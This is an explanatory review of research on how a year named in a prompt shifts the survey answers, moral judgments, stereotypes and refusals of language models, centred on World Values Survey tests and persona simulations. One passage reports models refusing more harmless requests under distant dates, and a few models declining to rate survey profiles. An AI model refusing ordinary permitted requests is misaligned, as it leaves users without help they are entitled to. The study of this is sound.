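# How a past or future year in the prompt changes the moral and social norms that language models express

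## What it means to put a year in the prompt

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues text. Developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages. What it writes depends on the prompt, which is the text it is given, and a prompt can contain a year. Researchers have begun to test whether a past or future year changes the opinions, moral judgments and stereotypes in a model's answers, or which requests the model refuses. Their results are hard to compare, partly because a year can be put in a prompt in several quite different ways.

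One question from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries since 1981, shows how much moral views differ. It asks whether homosexuality can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) pooled answers from 40 countries, given between about 1999 and 2023, in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. The average was 3.58, with a standard deviation of 3.21, which is a lot of disagreement on a ten-point scale.

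### Four kinds of date prompt

Daryani and colleagues also put the question to four language models. One of their prompts begins "Consider adults living in Argentina in 2017," then gives the survey question and asks for the probability that a member of this population would choose each of the ten points. This is a *dated respondent prompt*, which asks for the answers of a person or population living in a named year, or born in one. The model is asked to predict other people's views of homosexuality rather than give its own, so a prediction of low acceptance is not a sign that the model disapproves.

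We could replace the Argentine adults with the sentence "Today is 1 June 1955." This is a *bare date*, a date stated as a fact about the present with no instruction to play anyone. The scale is the same, but it is no longer clear whose answer the model should give. The model might reply as the modern assistant it usually is, treat the date as a mistake, or take it as a cue to sound like someone from 1955.

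Bare dates are also the only kind of date prompt that most users receive without asking for it. They usually appear in the system prompt, the text that a developer, an operator or the serving software places before the conversation and that the model reads as standing instructions or context. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined chat templates, the code that turns a user's message into the model's actual input, and found that templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI all insert a date, nearly always the current one. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's servers add the date for GPT-5.1, even when the user leaves the system prompt empty.

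Even when a prompt adds only a date, small choices such as where the date appears can change a model's answers. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, includes questions about 80 local units that the reform absorbed into others. Under a plain system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old map in 6% of its answers. When the system prompt set the date to 1 January 2025, it did so in at least 80%. Which map a model used also depended on whether the date was in the system prompt or in the question. These questions test facts about wards rather than norms, but the results are a reason to be careful about treating all date-only prompts as equivalent.

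A third option is a *period-author prompt*, which asks the model to write as a certain kind of author from a given year or decade, such as "Write as a magazine columnist of 1955 on whether homosexuality can be justified." *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such requests, with authors like "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". The model produces prose rather than a number, and the genre shapes that prose as much as the year does. A columnist writes for an editor and a readership, so a faithful imitation might be more guarded or harsher than what the same person would have told a friend.

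Finally, the prompt can include the instruction "Ignore everything you know from after 1955." Researchers use this *prompted knowledge cutoff* mainly to test forecasting. If they want to test how well a model predicts share prices for 2010 to 2015, its training data may already contain those prices. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a model with a cutoff of 2018 that is asked for the year of the Tokyo Olympics. It should answer 2020, the scheduled year, because the pandemic that delayed the games to 2021 has not happened yet. An answer of 2021 is *hindsight leakage*, which means that knowledge from after the cutoff has got into the answer. Attitudes can leak too, because the instruction does not mention them. A model could drop every fact about the decades after 1955 and still put homosexuality at 9 out of 10.

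So the same question and year can be a request to estimate a poll, to answer assuming an unusual date, to write a pastiche or to ignore some facts. There is no good reason to expect these four requests to produce the same number, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Why a year has any effect

Training text comes from many decades. The next words in a 1955 editorial differ from those in a 2015 blog post, so a model that predicts both well has to learn how dates, genres, kinds of speaker and opinions are connected. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) borrow the phrase "a superposition of perspectives" for this in their survey of the research, *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*. The model has learned from a very large number of writers who disagree with one another, and the prompt makes some of their ways of speaking more likely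 than others. A year in the prompt can do this, and so can a country or an occupation.

A year in the prompt is a noisy cue for two reasons. First, many documents carry no date, and *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* suggests that missing timestamps are one reason models fail to set later knowledge aside. Second, text about 1955 differs from text written in 1955. Memoirs, school textbooks and film scripts describe the period from outside and tend to dwell on whatever looks strange now, so a model that learned about 1955 from them might produce a caricature. Underwood and colleagues find something similar with the nineteenth century. Recent models exaggerate the features of old prose that depart from present-day norms, so that characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become excessively pious.

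A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a questionnaire. Developers correct this with a second stage of training, called instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with suitable responses and often human ratings of the model's answers. The model then behaves like an assistant, with a default tone, a tendency to decline certain requests and, on many moral topics, a fairly recognisable present-day outlook. These defaults can counteract the effect of a year in the prompt.

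Developers can greatly reduce hindsight by training a *historically bounded model*, which learns only from text written before a stated date. Talkie 1930, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford introduced in 2026, is an example. Such a model's answers still don't necessarily reflect the norms of any one year, because its training text covers a long period.

### Turning answers into numbers

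Researchers have measured four things, and each needs its own procedure before anyone can compare 1955 with 2025.

*Stated opinions* are the most direct. Following older work in social psychology, Ma and colleagues describe an attitude as a durable orientation toward something and an opinion as its visible expression; values are broader and change more slowly. To measure a model's opinion, a researcher can read the probabilities it assigns to the answer options "A", "B" and "C", or let it write freely and classify the text. The two methods do not always give the same result. Daryani and colleagues instead had the model write out what share of the population would choose each option, which researchers call a *verbalized distribution*. They chose this method because earlier work had found that it matches human survey results better than the alternatives. Multiplying each option by its share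 and adding the results gives a mean to compare with the survey's. If a model puts 40% of people at 1, 20% at 5 and 40% at 10 (invented figures), the mean is 0.4 + 1 + 4 = 5.4. Daryani and colleagues repeated every request ten times and averaged the distributions, because a model's answer can vary from one request to the next.

*Moral judgments* can come from the same kind of scale, but another method is to have the model complete a sentence with a verdict. Liga and Yu (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, use openings such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and check whether "justified" or "wrong" comes next. This takes little compute and doesn't require the model to play a role, but it is less clear what the score measures. In all 14 models that Liga and Yu examined, the internal components that change the moral verdict also affect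 every other kind of normative judgment they tested, so a shift in the score may reflect general approval or disapproval rather than anything specifically moral. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) also found, in models that are now old, that swapping the pair of moral words affected the scores more than changing the type of prompt did. An experiment that changes both the year and the verdict words would therefore be very hard to interpret.

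Researchers usually measure *stereotypes* by counting. They might ask a model for a hundred short stories about a doctor and count how many of the doctors are women, or compare the probabilities of two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Past years make the results harder to interpret. In many countries, few doctors were women in 1955, so a male doctor in a story set that year could be a stereotype or just a reasonable guess. Researchers can't use the count to distinguish the two without employment figures from the time.

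Zahran and colleagues measured how often six models refused 100 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. A separate classifier labeled each response as a refusal or not. Dates between 2024 and 2026 made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate in any of the models. More distant dates sometimes did. One small Llama model's refusal rate rose from 6% to between 18% and 22%.

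### Three questions to put to a result

Prim mid-century norms probably had little to do with that last figure. The dates that raised refusals include 1941 and 1963, but also two in the far future. Three separate questions help with cases like this.

Measuring the effect of a year requires running the same prompt without it. Daryani and colleagues ran three versions of each item: one about "a population of adults", one that named a country, and one that named a country and a year. The difference between the answers to the last two is the year's effect, but some of it is noise. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran nine models on standard tests with every date of 2024 in the system prompt, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst day. The differences followed no pattern, with a typical correlation of 0.02 between date and score,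 and a date that helped one model was about as likely to hurt another. These questions have right answers, and opinions may behave differently. Still, if changing the day within 2024 can shift accuracy this much, a single comparison between 1955 and today shows very little about the effect of naming 1955.

*Did it move to where people of that time stood?* A model's answers can shift in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Suppose a country's average on the homosexuality question rose from 3 in 1999 to 6 in 2017, and a model gives 5.5 and 6 for the two years (again, invented figures). The model has the direction right but captures only a sixth of the change. It could also overshoot and give 1.5 for 1999. Both results would look like successes in a study that reports only that "the model became more conservative".

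A year in the prompt does not by itself determine whose view the answer reports. Ma and colleagues adopt a definition of an attitude that has three parts: a topic, a process that evaluates it, and an agent that does the evaluating, which they take to be the model itself. That definition fits a plain question, and perhaps one with only a date added. It fits poorly when the prompt asks the model to answer as a respondent from a given year, because the model is then describing other people's attitudes. Showing whether such answers reflect the model's own dispositions or a role it plays would require different evidence. People living in the same year also disagree, and Underwood and colleagues note that they did so as much in 1876 as in 2026. One of their test questions asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A commission of the colonial government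 wrote in 1882 that Macaulay's advocacy was decisive. In 1922, the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu stressed that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous minute. Who was writing probably explains more of this disagreement than the forty years between the two texts.

To answer the second question, researchers need a record from the time, and the only real options are surveys and texts. Surveys are better where they exist, because interviewers ask a sample of the population the same question and the results are already numerical. The World Values Survey has no data for 1955, so researchers have to use texts from the period. They can't ask living people to write substitutes, because nobody alive can reliably write as a Victorian would have.

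Survey data and historical texts both have gaps that are not random. In the survey data that Daryani and colleagues used, missing answers cluster on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. For example, they had to drop the question about homosexuality for Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Peru and Turkey because too few respondents had a recorded answer in at least one round. The gaps in texts depend on who was able to publish. Underwood and colleagues sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from Bombay, Madras, Peking and Tokyo, but they still describe their benchmark as grounded disproportionately in elite experience. Testing whether a model can represent a random sample of people from the streets of 1850 would require a different benchmark, which they think would be very difficult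 to build.

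## Forty countries in named survey years: the World Values Survey test

The question about homosexuality is one of ten that Daryani and colleagues put to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. Whenever they named a year, they used a dated respondent prompt. The survey shows how the real respondents answered. They did not ask any model to play a person or give it a bare date.

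The World Values Survey runs in rounds, called waves, several years apart. Daryani and colleagues used the four waves between about 1999 and 2023 and kept the 40 countries that took part in the latest wave and at least two of the others. Fourteen countries have four surveys and 26 have three, which gives 134 combinations of country and survey year. Each combination had its own prompt, and other prompts left out either the year or both the year and the country.

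When a model refused or didn't return usable percentages, the study discarded the answer and asked again until it had all ten repeats. The results therefore don't measure refusals, so they can't show, for example, whether naming 1999 makes a model more or less willing to answer a question about abortion.

### From percentages to a place on a map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel noticed that much of the variation between countries in the survey lies along two dimensions, which they used as the axes of a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. People near the survival end care most about economic and physical security, while those near the self-expression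 end put more weight on tolerance, gender equality, political participation and running their own lives.

Eight numbers determine a country's position on the traditional axis: the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, the acceptability of abortion, and how many people name independence, determination, religious faith and obedience as qualities children should learn. Five numbers determine its position on the survival axis: acceptance of homosexuality, happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, and a "post-materialism" score for valuing free speech and a say in government over order and stable prices. The thirteen numbers come from ten questions because the question about children supplies four.

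*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) had already used the map's ten questions to study language models, but it averaged each country's survey years into one position, so it could not measure movement over time.

Working through one item makes the distances on this map easier to interpret. Suppose a model puts 60% of a country's adults in 2000 at 1 on the homosexuality scale, 25% at 5 and 15% at 10. (These percentages and the ones for 2018 below are invented.) The expected value is 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.35. To put all thirteen numbers on a common scale, Daryani and colleagues subtract the survey's average for the item and divide by its standard deviation, which for homosexuality are 3.58 and 3.21. The standardized score is (3.35 − 3.58) / 3.21 = −0.07.

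Now suppose that for 2018 the model puts 35% at 1, 30% at 5 and 35% at 10. The expected value is 5.35 and the standardized score is 0.55, an increase of 0.62. The country's position on the survival axis is the average of five such scores, with the sign flipped for items where a high number belongs to the survival end. If the other four scores don't change, this two-point rise on the homosexuality scale, which would be a very large change in public opinion, moves the country by 0.62 / 5, or about 0.12, on the map. The average country is 0.40 from the map's centre.

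### Where the models put a country when no year is given

When the prompt named only a country, the models were fairly accurate, with an average distance from the latest survey that ranged from 0.153 for Gemini to 0.238 for Qwen. When it named neither a country nor a year, they were off by 0.49 to 0.62, which is worse than putting every country in the middle of the map.

The four models' average error in placing a country was 0.09 for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were also among the five places with the largest errors. Daryani and colleagues point out that most of these places have official languages with plenty of text on the web, so a shortage of training data doesn't obviously explain the errors.

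Claude, GPT and Qwen also put countries too close to the self-expression end, by 0.04 to 0.12. Some of this may come from the questions on homosexuality and abortion. The models put the average acceptability of homosexuality at 4.32, against 3.58 in the survey, and that of abortion at 4.14, against 3.23. The comparison is rough, since the survey's averages pool individual respondents and some countries have no usable answers to these questions. Still, the models seem to overestimate how permissive people are on both.

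To find out what period an undated answer resembled, the researchers looked for the survey wave with the closest position, leaving out four countries that had barely moved. On average, the closest wave was older than the country's latest survey by 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude. They took this to mean that a model's picture of a country is several years out of date.

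The models look out of date on this measure, but it can only err in that direction. No wave is later than the latest one, so any inaccuracy pushes the average lag above zero, even for a model with an up-to-date picture. Of the 36 remaining countries, 22 have three waves and 14 have four. Picking a wave at random for each country would land on the latest one 30% of the time, and the average pick would be 1.2 waves old. For Claude, the latest wave was nearest in 36% of countries, and the nearest wave was 0.97 waves back on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.25, which includes the 1.2 expected from random picks.

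On average, Claude's placements were about as far from the latest wave (0.180) as from the one before it (0.184), and further from older waves. They seem to belong somewhere in the last two waves, but this method can't date them more precisely. Gemini and Qwen matched the latest wave in 56% and 58% of countries, clearly more often than chance. For those two, "roughly current, with some error" fits the data about as well as "five years behind".

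A larger study, *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), ran into the same ambiguity. It combined the World Values Survey with the International Social Survey Programme, another long-running set of polls, and tested six models on questions from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. When the prompt gave no year, the models' answers were closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases. On questions with exactly two survey years, Llama-3.3-70B's answers to these undated prompts were closer to the newer survey 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

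### What naming the year changes

Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy. The average change in distance from the truth ranged from 0.005 further for Claude to 0.009 closer for GPT. GPT showed a small gain in one statistical test, but the gain disappeared when Daryani and colleagues resampled the countries. They conclude that the year has no independent effect.

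The comparison is between prompts that name no year and prompts that name the most recent survey year. A model that receives no year probably describes something close to the present anyway, so the two prompts are nearly equivalent. The result shows that naming a recent year won't correct an outdated picture, but it doesn't show what happens when the prompt names an old year, so we can't conclude from it that dates have no effect.

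The study's data suggest that old years change the answers, because a model's estimates for a country's first and last surveys usually differ. A little of that difference may come from the wording of the survey questions, which changed in the prompts along with the year. One answer to the happiness question changed from "quite happy" to "rather happy" after the earliest of the four waves, and the list of children's qualities grew from ten to eleven.

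Saha and colleagues built 10,360 pairs, each with the same question and country in an older and a newer year, and compared the models' answers, with and without the year in the prompt, to the survey's. Their error measure is how far people would have to move along the answer scale to turn the model's percentages into the survey's, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible error. They used the same measure for how much public opinion had changed between the two surveys.

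Where opinion had changed by at least 0.20, naming the older year reduced the error in all six models, by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. Shifts this large make up only 390 of the 10,360 pairs. Where opinion had changed by less than 0.10, naming the older year made the answers slightly worse on average. Naming the newer year helped little however much opinion had changed, which is consistent with the findings of Daryani and colleagues.

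These figures may understate the benefit of including a year in the prompt. To avoid testing models on countries they have no information about, Saha and colleagues dropped the quarter of cases in which a model's undated answer was furthest from every available survey. That is sensible for their main purpose, but it also removes the cases in which a year could have helped most.

The effect of naming the older year also depended on the subject of the question. Among pairs with a change of at least 0.10, it helped most for questions about family and, within the World Values Survey, for those about religion and moral attitudes. Even for the moral questions, the average gain was small. For questions about social inequality, naming the older year slightly hurt.

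### How much of the real movement the models reproduced

Daryani and colleagues measured movement by dividing the distance between the model's estimates for a country's first and last survey years by the distance between the country's surveyed positions in those years. A ratio of 1 means that the model reproduced all of the movement. The ratio is unreliable for a country that moved away and then back, because its first and last positions are close together and dividing by a small distance inflates the ratio. The best evidence therefore comes from ten countries whose paths were fairly straight: Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kyrgyzstan, the Netherlands, Romania, Serbia, Taiwan, Thailand and Turkey.

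For these ten, Claude had the lowest median ratio (0.45) and Qwen the highest (0.68), with Gemini at 0.56 and GPT at 0.58, so the models typically reproduced about half to two thirds of the change. All four confidence intervals lie below 1. The models usually got the direction roughly right. Across the 36 countries that had moved, the angle between the estimated and real movement was below 90° in 83–92% of cases.

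With all 36 countries included, the medians rise to between 0.61 and 0.90, and only those for Claude and GPT are clearly below 1. In a quarter of all cases, the model's estimates moved more than 20% further than the country did.

The models also overstated movement in the four countries that had barely changed (Colombia, Cyprus, the Philippines and Russia). The median measured movement in these countries was 0.097, while the models' estimates moved by 0.113 to 0.170. I wouldn't put much weight on this alone, and Daryani and colleagues treat it as purely descriptive. The four countries were chosen because their measured movement was so small, so almost any other estimate will look large by comparison. Saha and colleagues have a much larger set of stable cases, and found that models predicted a noticeable change in 30–36% of them.

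A model would underestimate large changes and overestimate small ones, as happened here, if it simply shifted every country by a similar amount in the same direction. This rule would work quite well because most countries did move toward secular and self-expressive values. The World Values Survey describes this as a general tendency in populations that become richer, better educated and longer-lived. A model could have learned this tendency from its training text without learning anything about what happened in Brazil or Romania.

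### Telling a general trend from a country's own history

Daryani and colleagues separated these two possibilities with a permutation test, which checks whether a match survives when you scramble the order. An invented country with surveys in 2000, 2006, 2012 and 2018 illustrates the test. The country moves toward the secular and self-expressive corner until 2006, goes straight back until 2012, and then moves in the original direction again. Its path has three steps, and so do the model's estimates for the same four years.

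1. For each period, take the angle between the model's step and the country's step and compute its cosine. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
2. Average the cosines over the country's steps.
3. Shuffle the model's steps across periods, so that its step for 2000–2006 might face what the country did in 2012–2018, and compute the average again. Three steps have six possible orders.
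4. Subtract the shuffled average from the original one.

Suppose a model applies the general trend and moves the country the same way each time. Its cosines are 1, −1 and 1, for an average of 0.33. Shuffling three identical steps changes nothing, so the difference is 0. A model that reproduces the detour has cosines of 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 1. In most of the six shuffled orders, its backward step falls in a period when the country moved forward, so the average over all six is 0.11. The difference is 0.89 because the model put the detour in the right period.

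The real differences were much smaller, averaging 0.123 for Gemini and 0.085 for Claude across the 36 countries. GPT's 0.049 and Qwen's 0.003 were not distinguishable from zero. Even for Gemini, the average cosine was 0.40 with the periods in the right order and 0.28 after shuffling, so about 70% of its agreement with the surveys doesn't depend on matching the right period.

The number of models that pass depends on which countries are included. Most countries have only two steps, so the only possible shuffle is to swap them. Among the 14 countries with three steps, Gemini, Claude and GPT all scored clearly above zero. In a separate test that excluded the nine countries with missing survey items, only Gemini did. Removing Iraq alone was enough to bring Claude's confidence interval down to zero. I'd say Gemini passes, Claude is borderline, GPT passes only on the countries with the most data,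 and Qwen fails every version of the test.

Qwen's estimates also moved the furthest of any model's, with a ratio of 0.68 in the ten countries with straight paths. Qwen would seem to have the best record of cultural change if we looked only at the amount of movement.

One weakness of the test is that a cosine ignores the size of a change. If a country's attitudes moved in one direction for twenty years, but mostly between 2006 and 2012, a model that spread the change evenly over the twenty years would not score any lower. The test can detect whether a model puts changes of direction in the right period, but not whether it correctly identifies when attitudes changed fastest.

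### Countries that turned back

India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe were the six countries that clearly reversed course. They are a useful check because a general trend gives the wrong answer for them. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120° at the same wave as the country's, and if the two steps around the turn were together at least half as long as the real ones. The length condition matters because two tiny steps can form a sharp angle. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned by 150°, close to the real 146°, but covered only 19% of the distance.

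Of the 24 cases (six countries and four models), seven had a sharp enough turn, and four met both conditions: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Two steps in random directions would form a turn of 120° or more a third of the time, or in eight of 24 cases. The models' steps aren't random, but seven sharp turns are weak evidence that the models have any record of these reversals. Japan is perhaps the exception, since three of the four models turned sharply at the right wave, although it is also one of the countries they placed least accurately.

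No model did best on everything.

| Model | Distance from latest survey, no year named | Lag in years | Share of movement, ten countries | Timing score, 36 countries | Reversals reproduced, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.123 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 0.45 | 0.085 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 0.58 | 0.049 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.003 | 0 |

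Daryani and colleagues call this pattern "temporal flattening". They worry that researchers who use models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents would study differences between generations with data that understate them. They also worry that giving a society much the same values for 1999 and 2023 makes those values look like part of its fixed nature. They caution, however, that a model may have absorbed more about a country's past than these answers show, and that putting a year in the prompt may be a poor way to draw it out.

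### What the map leaves out

Two or three steps per country is very little data for a claim about a trajectory. Attitudes could have changed and changed back between two surveys without showing up in the data. The period is also short, so if a model reproduces half of the change in Canada between 2000 and 2020, we can't infer what it would do with 1955, when the gap in attitudes is much larger.

The missing items affect the measurement of moral norms most. Besides homosexuality, Daryani and colleagues had to drop abortion for Egypt, Peru and Turkey. Egypt also lacks the question about God, and Iraq's position rests on eight of the thirteen numbers. They kept these countries and scored the models on the same reduced set of items. This keeps the comparison fair, but a model could be badly wrong about how Egyptian views of abortion and homosexuality changed without lowering its score.

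Even where the data are complete, the results on change describe combined positions, so a model could overestimate the change in acceptance of homosexuality, underestimate the change in trust, and still get the combined position right. Saha and colleagues scored each question separately and found large differences between topics. Where opinion had changed by at least 0.10, the models got the direction right in 94% of cases for family and 82% for life priorities, but in only 45–52% for democracy, social inequality and work, which is no better than chance. If this holds for other models, they track changes in family norms fairly well and changes in political attitudes hardly at all, a difference that a single figure for "cultural change" would not show.

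### Whose view the percentages describe

Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages partly because *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models can often state how a group's answers are distributed but fail to reproduce that distribution when they answer as the group. It calls this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". *BehaviorBench* (2026) confirms the gap for most general-purpose models, although models built to imitate human behaviour tend to do better when they answer repeatedly as individuals.

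The same gap limits what we can infer about a model's behaviour from the percentages. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to estimate what percentage of a national group chose each answer, and also to answer as a typical member of that group. For 37% of World Values Survey questions, the option to which a model gave the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose as a group member. Simulated individual respondents therefore need separate tests, because a model might correctly estimate that most people in a country chose "never justifiable" and then choose something else when answering as one of them.

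Both tasks are about other people, so even if Gemini's percentages matched the survey exactly in all 134 country-years, they wouldn't help us predict its answer to a user who asked for its own view.

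## Individual respondents with a survey date or birth year

Researchers usually make a model answer as one person by writing a short profile and putting a survey question after it. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. One of their prompts begins "Today is November 3, 2020" and continues in the first person with eight facts about a 53-year-old white woman, including that she is slightly conservative, leans Republican and doesn't attend church. The model then chooses one of five answers to a question about the state of the economy.

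The woman is an artificial respondent. Sun and colleagues calculated how common each characteristic was among 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. They then created the same number of artificial respondents by drawing each of the eight facts separately at random. Because this method ignores how the facts go together, it can produce strange people, such as an extremely liberal strong Republican. They aimed to reproduce the survey's totals rather than any one person's answers.

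Each voting prompt named the election and its two main candidates in the question, instead of stating today's date. Sun and colleagues tried this for three elections, using the survey's respondents from each year.

| Election | Democratic share in the survey | Democratic share among artificial respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 59.6% | 61.9% |
| 2016 | 52.3% | 51.9% and 52.0% (two runs) |
| 2020 | 58.9% | 57.4% (average of ten runs) |

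The 2012 election was the hardest to reproduce and 2016 the easiest. The published share for a second 2012 run is identical to the survey's, but this is probably a misprint, because the accompanying test shows a larger difference than in the first run. Three elections are too few to show whether accuracy falls for more distant years, and accuracy was higher for 2016 than for 2020.

The year may have contributed very little to these results. In the 2020 simulation, 99.96% of artificial Democrats chose Biden and 99.22% of artificial Republicans chose Trump. A strong Democrat probably voted for the Democrat in all three elections, so a model can get close to the total by relying on party alone. The survey's results may also have been in the model's training data, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They did not run the prompts with the wrong year or with no year, so the year's own effect is unknown.

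The simulation did much worse on the opinion questions. Sun and colleagues added the date to the prompt only for some of them, such as those that ask about "these days". The simulated respondents matched the survey on only one question out of ten, which was about income inequality. On same-sex marriage, 81% of real respondents aged 18–30 and 62% of those over 60 said it should be legal, compared with 91% and 73% in the simulation. The simulated gap between young and old was nearly right, but every age group was too accepting by 10 to 12 percentage points. In each age group, 9% to 15% of real respondents wanted no legal recognition for gay couples, but almost no simulated respondents did. Sun and colleagues suspect that this is because models are trained to avoid harmful answers.

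### Survey year, birth year and age

A year in a profile can stand for three things. The *period* is the time of the survey, when events such as a court ruling or an epidemic affect everyone at once. The *cohort* is the group of people born around the same time, who grew up with the same laws and schools. *Age* is how old someone is when they answer, and it matters if people change their views when they have children or retire, whatever the decade.

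A woman born in 1945 is 30 in 1975 and 70 in 2015. Suppose the national average on the ten-point homosexuality question is 3 in 1975 and 6 in 2015 (all scores here are invented). In 1975 her cohort is fairly young and scores 0.5 above the average, so her expected answer is about 3.5. By 2015 the cohort is among the oldest and scores 1 below the average, so her expected answer is about 5. Her expected answer has risen by 1.5 points, while her cohort has gone from more accepting than average to less. A prompt that gives only her birth year doesn't specify which of these two answers the model should give.

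These numbers also don't explain why her answer rose. Suppose that attitudes depend on all three things in a straight line:

attitude = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Because age is just the survey year minus the birth year, we can rewrite this as

attitude = (*a* + *p*) × survey year + (*c* − *a*) × birth year

Survey data can determine *a* + *p* and *c* − *a*, but not the three effects separately. If *a* + *p* is 0.05 points a year, people may become more accepting as they get older, or everyone may become more accepting over time, whatever their age. The data would look the same either way, so social scientists need further assumptions to choose between these explanations.

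A prompt writer can work out a respondent's age, birth year or survey date from the other two. For example, a respondent who was 53 in November 2020 was born in 1966 or 1967. A birth year alone does not establish when the respondent is answering the survey.

### Old norms in the reasoning, modern views in the answer

In *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, Geng, He and Trotta (2024) gave several models the sex, birth year and country of real respondents to the tenth round of the European Social Survey, but no survey date. The 16,132 respondents came from Germany, Greece, Bulgaria and Italy. One of the nine statements was that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with answers from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly).

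The first respondent in their data is a woman in Bulgaria who was born in 1945 and was in her mid-seventies when surveyed. Llama-2-7B's answer begins with the less progressive attitudes of 1945, followed by a statement that everyone should be free to live as they wish, regardless of sexual orientation. Its final rating is 3, "neither agree nor disagree", with Bulgarian norms and laws in the 1940s and 1950s given as the reason.

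That reasoning confuses cohort with period by treating the norms around the woman's birth as the norms she lives under now. She was a child in the 1940s and 1950s, and nobody surveyed her then. A Bulgarian in her seventies could well hold the modern view today, so that answer isn't necessarily a mistake. It also isn't hindsight leakage, because the prompt sets no earlier date for the answer.

Other models handled the same profile differently. DeepSeek-V2's answer distinguished the conservative views a woman of that generation might have grown up with from her later views, since many such people have changed their minds. It gave no number, citing too little information about her in the profile. Mistral-7B based its answer on discrimination in present-day Bulgaria and chose 4, "disagree", with no visible use of the birth year. Llama-3-8B also chose 4, without an explanation, and Llama-2-13B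 declined to give a rating. These are single answers, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Models' average answers over many respondents are not always too modern. GPT-3.5's average on this statement was close to the survey's, except for Germans born before 1940. Given the same profiles, GPT-4o portrayed people in all four countries as less accepting than they were, by 0.76 to 1.37 points on the five-point scale, with the largest error for Germany. Adding each respondent's occupation cut GPT-4o's average error from 1.06 to 0.19 points, so other details in the profile can matter a great deal even when the birth year stays the same.

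Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found errors in the other direction in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 to answer 16 questions about gender, politics and religion as each of 100 real respondents from the World Values Survey. The profiles included a decade of birth and an age band, which constrain the survey year only loosely. For example, someone born in the 1950s and aged 65 or over could be answering at any time from 2015 on.

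One of the respondents, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education, had agreed that university is more important for a boy than for a girl. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the simulated answer was "strongly disagree". The explanation mentioned past norms that favoured boys, but only as something he had left behind. A second method, in which the model first wrote claims that each fact about him might support, still produced "disagree". Unlike in the Bulgarian example, we know the real person's answer, and both simulated answers contradict it.

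The birth decade still had a strong effect by itself in one example from Yu and colleagues, but other facts about the respondent outweighed it. A model received one fact at a time and wrote claims about whether children suffer when their mother works for pay. When it received only "born in 1950s", all five claims said that children suffer. One of five said so when it received only "male", and none did when it received only a higher level of education. When it received a full profile of a married, non-religious professional from Western Europe, born in the 1950s, the model disagreed that children suffer.

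That may be a reasonable inference, since an educated man without a religion might well disagree. But the models did poorly across the whole sample. On the gender questions, they matched the person's exact answer 30–42% of the time, and Yu and colleagues call the overall accuracy only slightly better than chance. Yu and colleagues blame training on human ratings, which they say makes some views hard to shift. This problem affects personas in general, not just those with a birth year.

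### Too alike within groups, too different between them

Simulations tend to lose much of the disagreement among people born in the same year. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers varied too little, even at the highest randomness setting. When it answered as women on whether governments should reduce income differences, its answers showed almost no variation. Their average was close to the real one, so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem.

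A model that gives nearly everyone in a group the same answer can also exaggerate the difference between two groups, as it did with party supporters in the simulated 2020 election. The same could happen with birth cohorts. If people born in 1945 are somewhat less accepting on average, a model might have nearly all of them disapprove.

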